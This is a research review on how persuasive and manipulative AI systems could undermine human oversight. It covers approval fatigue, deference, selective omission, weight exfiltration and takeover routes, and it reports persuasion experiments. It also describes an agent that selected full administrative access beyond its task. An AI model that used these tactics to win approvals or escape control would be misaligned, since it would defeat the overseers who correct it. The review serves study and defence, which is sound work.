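# Manipulation of people by persuasive AI as a threat to human oversight, and the case for a human-factors response

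## How people oversee AI systems, and what counts as manipulating them

Human oversight of AI means people deciding whether to approve, check, restrict, correct or shut down an AI system. Hospitals, software companies and governments use it to catch what the safeguards inside the software miss, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. It depends on people judging for themselves, which has become less certain now that the systems they supervise can hold a conversation. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write their own, and they explain, recommend and answer objections. A system that talked its supervisors into a bad decision would escape their oversight without breaking any technical safeguard. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute,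 Gausen calls this kind of influence a "weak link" in other risks, including the loss of human control over AI.

In one ordinary case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an employee asked an AI agent to set up read-only access to the company's cloud bills. The agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, selected a role with full administrative control of the whole account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an automated check caught the mismatch. Without that check, the agent could have asked the employee to approve the role and given reasons that might all be true: the read-only role returns errors on two of the reports, the vendor's own guide uses the broader role, and approving it now would save an interruption later.

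Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about such requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth approve by default. However, 56% would never grant an agent the highest level of system access, and 67% were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task. That second rule is sensible, but the agent's reasons make the broad role look as if it fits the task.

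The employee's click is one of several decisions on which oversight rests.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | What they go on |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a single action | The person using the agent, at work or at home | The agent's request, and any preview of its effects |
| Granting standing permissions | The user, or an administrator for a whole company | Past experience with the agent, and the vendor's reputation |
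| Judging test results | Developers and outside evaluators | The model's answers and logs |
| Releasing a model | Managers at the company that built it | Reports from the people who tested it |
| Shutting a system down | The operator on duty, the developer, sometimes a regulator | Alarms, logs, and the system's own account of its actions |
| Making rules | Company boards, standards bodies, regulators, legislatures | Research, expert advice, lobbying |

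Mistakes range from a wrong approval that may damage one account to a wrong release that reaches every user of the model. Much of the information people rely on, especially in the upper rows, is text that the AI system itself wrote.

People tend to put off decisions about what an AI agent may do, even when they can set its permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved actions one at a time let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Another group could first write rules that set "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money and deleting files. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent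 made a request, and they let through about 60% of the excessive actions.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign people, train them, and put them in a position both to monitor a system and to intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) does not count someone as an overseer if they must click "approve" on every decision but exercise no real judgment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to, self-control (someone exhausted or drunk lacks it) and the motivation to do the job properly. The employee in the cloud case can intervene throughout, because the "deny" button works, but the agent's reasons change what the employee knows, or what they think they know.

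### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Much of the later research starts from the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind. The paper treats both as separate from coercion because people can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It can bypass someone's reasoning by influencing them without their awareness, or stir up an emotion that overrides a judgment they have already reached. A system can also manipulate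 people through their emotional dependence on it.

Deception means causing a false belief through a false statement or a misleading omission. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. An agent that shows the employee the two error messages is using rational persuasion. If it adds that everyone else on the team approved the same request within a minute, it applies social pressure, which is manipulative even if the remark is true. Describing the administrator role as read-only would be deception.

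Fair persuasion can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. They therefore distinguish process harm, which only manipulation causes, from outcome harm, which both manipulation and fair persuasion can cause. For oversight, the outcome matters at least as much as the process, because sound arguments alone can also lead an employee to grant the administrator role.

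The distinction is also, in their own words, "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same conversation. True facts selected to mislead are harder still to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a persuasive mechanism, and Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line at all. If the agent reports the two errors accurately but leaves out that a slightly wider read-only role would fix both, every sentence is true, yet the employee falsely believes that only the administrator role will do. That omission is misleading enough to count as deception. But every argument leaves things out, including those a conscientious colleague makes in a hurry, and nobody has a rule for how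 much a fair summary may omit.

One test, which Jones and Bergen take from the philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues, is whether people would stand by their new belief once they understood how they came to hold it. People who have been manipulated feel "played" when they find out, as the employee probably would on learning of the narrower role. But the test only works afterwards, and only if somebody discovers the omission.

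The 2024 definition of rational persuasion requires relevant facts and sound reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, also requires the persuader's goals to be transparent. An AI system that makes an honest case for something but hides why it favours it would meet the older definition but not the newer one. It would not clearly count as manipulation under either, because the person can still weigh the reasons. Much of the persuasion that could threaten oversight may fall between rational persuasion and manipulation in this way.

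Definitions written for people usually also depend on whether the speaker intended to mislead, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Jones and Bergen avoid this question by looking at behaviour. They call deception strategic when a system can give true answers but selectively gives false ones where instructions or rewards favour them. A model that invents a court case by mistake also misleads people, but its errors do not serve a goal.

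### Whose aim the persuasion serves

The aim behind a persuasive message can come from a person who misuses the AI system, such as a fraudster who has it write phishing emails, or from the company that built or runs the system. Jones and Bergen worried about chatbots funded by advertising, with control over their biases sold to the highest bidder. A preregistered trial by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, reported in the research newsletter The Commonplace (2026), now provides some evidence for this concern. In the trial, conversational AI nearly tripled people's choices of sponsored products, and users rarely noticed the steering.

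The aim can also come from the AI system itself. A misaligned AI is one that pursues an aim its developers or users did not intend. Jones and Bergen give the example of a system that learns to produce plausible statements instead of true ones. "Pursues" here describes what the system's behaviour tends towards, whether or not the system desires anything, and training can produce such tendencies without anyone choosing them. A system can also be misaligned without scheming. The agent that selected full administrative control may just have been taking the shortest route to finishing its task, with too little weight given to the limits on its access.

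The subject from here on is misaligned AI that persuades the people overseeing it. Evidence about fraudsters and advertisers is only partly relevant. It can show that people give in to persuasion by machines, and there is no obvious reason they would resist better if the aim were the system's own, but it can't show that a system would try to persuade anyone without being told to. The circumstances also differ, since an advertiser can test thousands of messages on the public and keep whatever sells, while a misaligned system may have to get past people whose job is to check on it.

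Some cases straddle the categories. For example, a company might choose to train a chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot might learn to flatter users, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

A system's propensity is how readily it does something, as distinct from whether it can. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and success separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they omitted that instruction and told it not to deceive. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so a low count of manipulative remarks is only weak evidence that a model has little effect on people.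 Because the researchers supplied the goal in both conditions, the studies measure how readily a model manipulates people in pursuit of a goal it has been given, and leave open how readily it would acquire one itself.

### Going along without being manipulated

Overseers can also fail without being manipulated, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inadequate checking. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session, and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a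 session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so real users may well do better. They would have to do much better for the results to be reassuring.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this decline by its common name, approval fatigue. People who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving, and a manipulative system could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. In the cloud case, the agent might get approval without giving any reason if its request for the administrator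 role were the sixtieth that afternoon.

Deference means adopting an AI system's view in place of one's own judgment, knowingly or not. It differs from automation bias, though the two are easily confused, because a person can check everything carefully and still defer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), experts who use an agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 professional analysts in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. A coin flip assigned the analysts' AI agent one of two defensible options, and the agent argued honestly for it. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both options were defensible, so nobody had missed an error. The researchers leave open whether the analysts "were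 persuaded or went along", and an outside observer would find it just as hard to tell.

### Kinds of safeguard

Technical measures are safeguards in the model or in the software around it. One example is the automated check that stopped the administrator role. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

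Human factors is the study of how people perform within technical systems, and the design of tasks, training and organisations around human limits. For example, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that teams treat reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as two separate checks, so that a developer who has done one does not assume they have done both. Governance measures are laws, standards and company rules that assign duties, limits and accountability. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Gaube and colleagues cite as one reason for their work, requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

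Many measures involve both technology and human factors. Software has to generate the preview in a request that shows what an action will do, but the preview's value depends on whether it makes people look more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes this effect as a hypothesis for future studies to test. Permissions matched to risk also involve both, since software lets safe actions run without asking, requires approval for risky ones and blocks a few entirely, while the overseer gets fewer interruptions and has more attention for the remaining requests. If company policy determines which actions are never allowed and administrators lock that list, the scheme is also a governance measure. Anyone who argues that human factors matter more than technology therefore has to say which part of the scheme produces the benefit.

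## The argument that persuasion could defeat oversight, and why more users and developers raise the risk

The worry that an AI system could talk its way out of human control depends on five claims.

1. A misaligned AI system would get further with its aim if people oversaw it less closely.
2. People hold the permissions that it lacks.
3. The system can influence those people.
4. Some of them will act on that influence.
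5. The result may be hard to reverse.

The agent that selected full administrative control of Anthropic's cloud account fits the first four claims. The broader role would let it finish sooner, an employee could grant that role, the agent could give true reasons for it, and a busy employee might well click "approve". The last claim probably fails, because the company could revoke the role the same afternoon. A case that fits all five would have to be more serious.

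An AI system would gain from looser oversight even if it didn't crave power, because almost any aim is easier to reach if people don't switch the system off, correct it or limit what it can use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, say that a misaligned system might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown for this reason. They also describe two ways a system can become misaligned. Sometimes developers train it on a goal that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at getting the answers right, so the training in effect rewarded persuading the overseer. In other cases the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. One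 agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

That agent would not have benefited from looser oversight, and neither would a chatbot that answers one question and stops. The claim is most convincing for a system that pursues a goal over many steps and has enough information about its situation to plan with the people who could stop it in mind. Even then, the claim is only about whether looser oversight would help the system. Whether the system would tend to seek it is a separate question, and Bengio and colleagues list such propensities among the main things experts disagree about.

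The least controversial of the five claims is that people hold the relevant permissions. A customer-service chatbot can do little damage, but the same model with access to cloud computing might set up new computing resources for itself or copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. People decide what the model can access, though Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to skimp on limits that take time or money. A system that already has a permission doesn't need to persuade anyone to grant it, so generous permissions weaken the argument about persuasion but make the underlying problem worse. Staff at AI companies hold some of the most sensitive permissions. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake and colleagues (2025) want companies to cover the manipulation of their own employees in safety cases, which are structured arguments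 that a system is safe enough to use.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, writes that a RAND team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. The team worked out in detail how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change, and concluded that this would be immensely hard but not impossible. An AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating once no people were left to support it. The team thought the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

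This supports the idea that people are a bottleneck, and also means that people who refuse to help can stop the attempt. It is weaker evidence about oversight in general, because causing extinction is far harder than getting an unsafe model released, and because the team asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether one would try.

### Influence, action and lasting damage

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, give several reasons to expect AI systems to persuade people well. A system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best. It never tires of a conversation. It can take on a role, such as a mental health professional, and people may trust it as if it were qualified. They also note that AI systems lack body language and first-hand experience, and that many people distrust new technology, which could make these systems less persuasive.

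Experiments have since settled part of this argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, and reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that AI systems do as well outside the laboratory.

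In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) defends the strongest version of the claim about influence, arguing that AI systems are reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders in the near future and that this ability would be key to many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Linch has in mind the abilities of someone substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not hypnosis or arguments that nobody can resist. Persuaders like Clinton and Zhou have changed the course of governments, but they have also failed to persuade many people.

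Changing what someone thinks does not necessarily change what they do. Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues between opinions, which are the answers people give when asked, and attitudes, which are their inclinations to approach or avoid something. They consider changes in attitude more dangerous because attitudes are closer to action. An employee who believes an approval request is fine only has to click to approve it, but releasing a model takes meetings, reports and usually several signatures, which give people more chances to have second thoughts. The claim that people will act on an AI's influence is therefore most plausible for the smallest decisions.

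People can undo most small decisions, whereas Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The clearest way this could happen is for a model's weights to leave the company that holds them. Burtell and Woodside point out that a thief can copy stolen weights across the internet, unlike a stolen centrifuge. Persuasion could also make up for abilities that a system lacks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, a step towards running copies of themselves. That may no longer be true, but even if it is, a helpful person could pass the check for the system.

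The argument depends on all five claims, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who considers each claim 80% likely, given the ones before it, should consider the whole argument only about 33% likely. Specialists also disagree about where the argument is weak. *Persuasion Undermining Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, surveyed selected researchers about concrete scenarios in which AI persuasion compromises the development, containment, oversight or governance of AI. Their opinions on which scenarios were riskiest were highly mixed, partly because they disagreed about how well AI persuasion works.

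### People who help an AI system on purpose

An AI system could also get help from people it has not misled. Bengio and colleagues note that some people may want to remove restrictions from AI systems for ethical reasons, particularly as people become more emotionally attached to these systems, and that others may believe less human control would be good. They consider it very uncertain how common these motives are and whether people who have them could direct a future system to undermine control.

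The best-known case involves an engineer assigned to check the system. In 2022 Google asked Blake Lemoine to investigate whether LaMDA, its conversational language model, used discriminatory language. Lemoine began to suspect during his conversations with the model that it was sentient, and eventually decided that it was, as Burtell and Woodside recount. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and Lemoine then went public. Google had not intended the model to convince anyone that it was sentient, and leading philosophers of mind doubted that systems like LaMDA were conscious.

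Lemoine did not release the model or loosen any restriction on it, so oversight did not fail. Other people at Google had to agree before anything changed, and they didn't. The outcome might have been different if Lemoine had been able to act alone. The model was also far less capable than those of 2026, he was testing it professionally, and apparently nobody had trained it to win him over.

The definition of manipulation poorly fits someone who lifts a restriction out of concern for an AI system's welfare, because they might understand exactly what happened and stand by the decision. They might even be right about the system's welfare. Their decision is still a problem for oversight because one person would have settled a contested question for everyone else. Training people to spot lies wouldn't help much, because the system may not have told any.

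Most people who feel attached to a chatbot have no say over its restrictions. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a user who wants to remove its restrictions doesn't have to persuade the company that made it.

### How the risk grows with use

Suppose that each decision about an AI system has a small probability *p* of going wrong. It then goes right with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* decisions are independent of one another, they all go right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one failure is

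1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over a thousand decisions, 63% over ten thousand, and nearly 100% over a hundred thousand. The risk rises because there are more opportunities for failure, even if no individual becomes more gullible.

The value of *p* is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 1 in 100, a thousand decisions would make failure almost certain, while at 1 in a million they would carry a risk of only 0.1%. *p* is the product of how often a system tries to get a bad decision and how often the person approves it. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of the dangerous commands without any persuasion. If real users were as careless, *p* would be 1 in 10,000 only if a harmful request came up about once in every 8,600 decisions. For routine approvals, the risk may therefore depend much more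 on how often a system makes harmful requests than on how persuasive it is.

The formula also assumes that decisions fail independently, which is hard to defend when millions of people are talking to the same model. For example, there might be a 1% chance that a widely used model has learned a line of argument that works on people, in which case each decision goes wrong 1% of the time. Otherwise, none do. On average, each decision still goes wrong 1 time in 10,000, but all the failures happen in the case where the model has learned the argument.

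| Number of decisions | At least one failure, if decisions are independent | At least one failure, if all depend on one model | Average number of failures if the model has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 1% | 1,000 |

When many users share one model, the simple formula overstates the chance that anything goes wrong and understates how bad it could be, because adding users barely changes the chance of a failure but makes the failure larger. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. For instance, a second approver adds less protection if the same model has briefed both approvers.

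Burtell and Woodside foresaw a version of this for society as a whole, arguing that if machines come to hold most of the persuasive power, people's beliefs may become highly correlated with those of the machines. Ideas usually spread slowly, as people persuade one another, but an AI system could address millions of people directly and shift mass opinion quickly. That would matter most for legislatures and regulators, which depend on public opinion and the advice of others. On the other hand, a thousand similar mistakes are easier to notice than one, and a developer that finds the flaw can correct the model for everybody at once. This is reassuring only if the mistakes are found before they do serious harm.

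### Which users count

OpenAI's ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users to 700 million within a year, according to 2025 figures from Bengio and colleagues. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, but fewer than one in ten do in many poorer countries.

Putting 700 million into the formula would make the result certain but meaningless, because almost none of these people can release a model, change its safeguards or shut it down. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no oversight powers to give up, and someone who gives an agent access to their email mostly puts their own affairs at risk. Workers matter more, because they may be able to approve actions on an employer's systems. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% the previous December. Many of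 these workers presumably have no special permissions either.

For the gravest decisions, *n* is small. If a hundred people at an AI company each made ten relevant decisions a year, *n* would be 1,000, however many customers the company had. But *p* could rise, because a system that needed one particular person's approval could concentrate on that person.

The risk also depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of people making them. An employee who answers 40 requests a day for 250 working days makes 10,000 decisions in a year, which gives a 63% chance of at least one failure under the original assumptions. Giving existing users more agents can therefore raise the risk as much as adding users does.

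Many of these failures would do no lasting harm. If only one wrong approval in a thousand were irreversible, the chance of an irreversible failure would be about 1% over 100,000 independent decisions and 63% over ten million. Enough agents in enough companies could easily reach ten million approvals. Even so, the argument from numbers supports a prediction of steady small accidents much more strongly than one of permanent loss of control.

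### Why developers are a separate problem

Each new developer adds an organisation with its own tests, permissions, managers and habits, and some of these organisations will be careless. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments and developers to foster robust safety cultures. Safety culture largely determines whether a junior employee can stop a release, or whether anyone looks into an odd request from an agent.

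When developers differ in how careful they are, their number is a poorer guide to the risk than the quality of the worst ones. As an invented example, suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance of a serious oversight failure in a given year. The chance of at least one failure is then 4.9%. Adding five equally careful developers would raise it to 9.6%, while adding a single developer with a 10% chance of failure would raise it to 14.4%.

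Published safety plans are one rough sign of a company's safety culture. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and that most such measures remain voluntary. Having or lacking such a document doesn't prove that a company's safety culture is good or bad.

Burtell and Woodside estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had probably cost millions of dollars, which was too much for a hobbyist but affordable for many companies and universities and nearly every government. Running an open model of that size on rented computers, however, cost less than $20 an hour. Anyone can therefore become responsible for overseeing an open-weight model without having built one, and they can remove safeguards the original developer put in.

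However, more developers could limit the harm from a persuasive flaw in any one model. If people relied on many different models, the flaw would affect fewer decisions, and one model could help check another. This benefit disappears when new developers build on the same open-weight model, because they inherit any flaws it has. Each developer also oversees the model in its own way, and some do so badly.

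### Objections in principle

One objection is that people evolved to be hard to manipulate. Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy tricks left for a stranger to discover. Evidence from political persuasion is consistent with this argument. Canvassing in the United States has small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* partly agrees with the objection, because persuading others has long affected people's reproductive success, which may have left less room for machines to do better.

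Barnes does not think the evolutionary argument settles the matter, because it concerns short encounters with people we have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably influence us far more, and most persuaders are limited by the hours they can spend with each person, but an AI assistant is not. Barnes imagines one that is reliably right about things its user can check, so that the user starts to trust it on things they can't. It wouldn't have to convince anyone permanently, as long as people preferred its advice to other sources and came back before the effect wore off. The situation of an overseer who works with an agent every day is closer to this than to a conversation with a stranger.

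*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the same reply and rejects the comparison of an AI system to a salesman. People will usually benefit from trusting the system, so resisting manipulation depends on noticing the rare piece of slanted advice and investigating it. Someone who was wary of everything the system produced would lose most of its value.

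*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) extends the argument to persuasion without deception. The easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence, much as a financial market maker earns money by offering trades that leave both sides better off. An AI system could be extraordinarily good at finding actions that serve both the person and itself, and Binder treats this ability as a lower bound on how persuasive it could be. Watching for deception would not protect people from this kind of persuasion, because the reasons it gives are true. In the cloud case, each extra permission might save the employee some time, and after fifty such permissions the agent could hold more access than anyone would have granted at once. If the company benefits on balance, however, it has made a good decision and lost nothing. Harm requires bad effects that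 arrive later or fall on somebody else, and a careful overseer can look for those.

Sceptics also doubt that an AI system could easily gain influence through persuasion, even if people can be persuaded. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that success in experiments has carried over to the outside world. Bengio and colleagues suggest some reasons: distributing a message often costs more than writing it, being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in an experiment, and people hear competing views.

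These obstacles are smaller inside an organisation that uses AI agents. The agent already has the overseer's attention, because reading its requests is part of the job. Competing views may be missing if the agent also wrote the logs and the summary. The agent also only has to make one technical request look reasonable, not change anyone's politics. But a misaligned system risks more than the small sum an advertiser loses on a failed advertisement, because a clumsy attempt to influence an engineer could lead to an investigation and a shutdown. This should deter a system that plans ahead, at least from flagrant manipulation, but it would do little to prevent slanted advice that looks like an honest mistake.

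Finally, a sufficiently capable system might not need people's cooperation, because it could break through technical safeguards or do so much of the work itself that nobody's permission mattered. Barnes accepts that once AI systems can plan strategically better than any human, manipulation becomes only one of many ways to gain power. Barnes rates the threat from persuasion, taken separately from misalignment, as perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from misalignment. But the two threats overlap, and Barnes guesses that about a quarter of catastrophic scenarios involving misaligned AI would include society-wide persuasion and almost all would include some deception.

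Tadepalli describes the classic worry as one about an early period, when an AI system cannot yet act in the world on its own but could convince people to act for it. If that period is short, persuasion matters less. Linch has moved somewhat toward this view since seeing recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. But automation would also leave people with fewer decisions, and those that remained, such as whether to let the research continue and how much computing power to give it, would depend heavily on information from the systems themselves. A system might not need superhuman persuasion to get a decision that favored it.

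## Experiments on how well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI systems can out-persuade human experts in short text conversations. The researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is also the first author of two other large studies of AI persuasion. Much of what researchers know about the subject therefore comes from one group, which recruits British adults through the same website.

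The first three experiments measured opinions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to argue with facts and evidence. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

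The researchers tried hard to find people who could win.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and hourly pay | Effect on opinion, in points | AI systems' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None; £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations; £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research; £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
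| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice; £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 ordinary people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues everyone would argue. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The best persuader in each group except the ordinary public won £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned bonuses averaging about £8 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI systems.

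AI seems to have outperformed even the best individuals, as well as the group averages. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and the best of them still fell four points short of the AI average. The researchers adjusted individual estimates towards the group's average because each person held only a few conversations. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (some debaters took part twice) looked significantly better than AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

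### How to read an effect in percentage points

The effect is the difference between two averages:

effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating after the control chat.

If the control group averaged 50 at the end and the people who talked to an AI system averaged 63, the effect would be 13 points, about what the AI systems achieved. This is an average difference, so it doesn't mean that 13% of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, or a quarter might have moved by 52 while the rest didn't move.

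A rating also has to cross some threshold before it changes a decision, so an average effect matters most for close decisions. Among people who had opposed a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Many of them may have started close to the middle, where a small push is enough. Suppose an evaluator will approve a model's release once they are more than 50% confident that it is safe. A 13-point push would change the decision of an evaluator who started at 45%, but not that of one who started at 10%.

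### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues built a coaching tool that let 43 of the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's views. At any point in an old transcript, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then tried again on the same issues.

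After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims per conversation. However, their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The debaters had trailed the AI systems in their original experiment by 6.0 points, and they trailed those in the new experiment by 4.1.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The unrestricted systems averaged 294 words per message and took less than a second to write each one, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems were almost exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. In an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg suggests these limits as a safeguard that AI companies and regulators could use.

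The restricted systems were still about twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so its results cannot separate their effects. Some of the original gap may come from the chat software, which stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Those rules kept AI-written text out of the human participants' messages, but a professional campaigner would not normally work under them.

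### What makes an AI system persuasive

Speed and length probably matter because they leave room for more information. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people. They could not tell why claims persuade people. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

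The idea came from an earlier and larger study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues, varying the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect on people's opinions. They used software to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and professional fact-checkers verified a sample of those checks.

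| Change to the AI system | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Automatic selection of the most persuasive reply, in open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same selection, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
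| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The gain from size is logarithmic. If training uses *k* times as much computation, the expected gain is about 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points, so a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2 points. That is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, which the researchers thought were equally large. The newer one differed in its post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from its initial mass of text. OpenAI presumably was not trying to make GPT-4o better at changing Britons' political views, so a company could make a model more persuasive without meaning to.

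The researchers also used post-training to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading system then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most, much as Burtell and Woodside had imagined two years earlier. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The method helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

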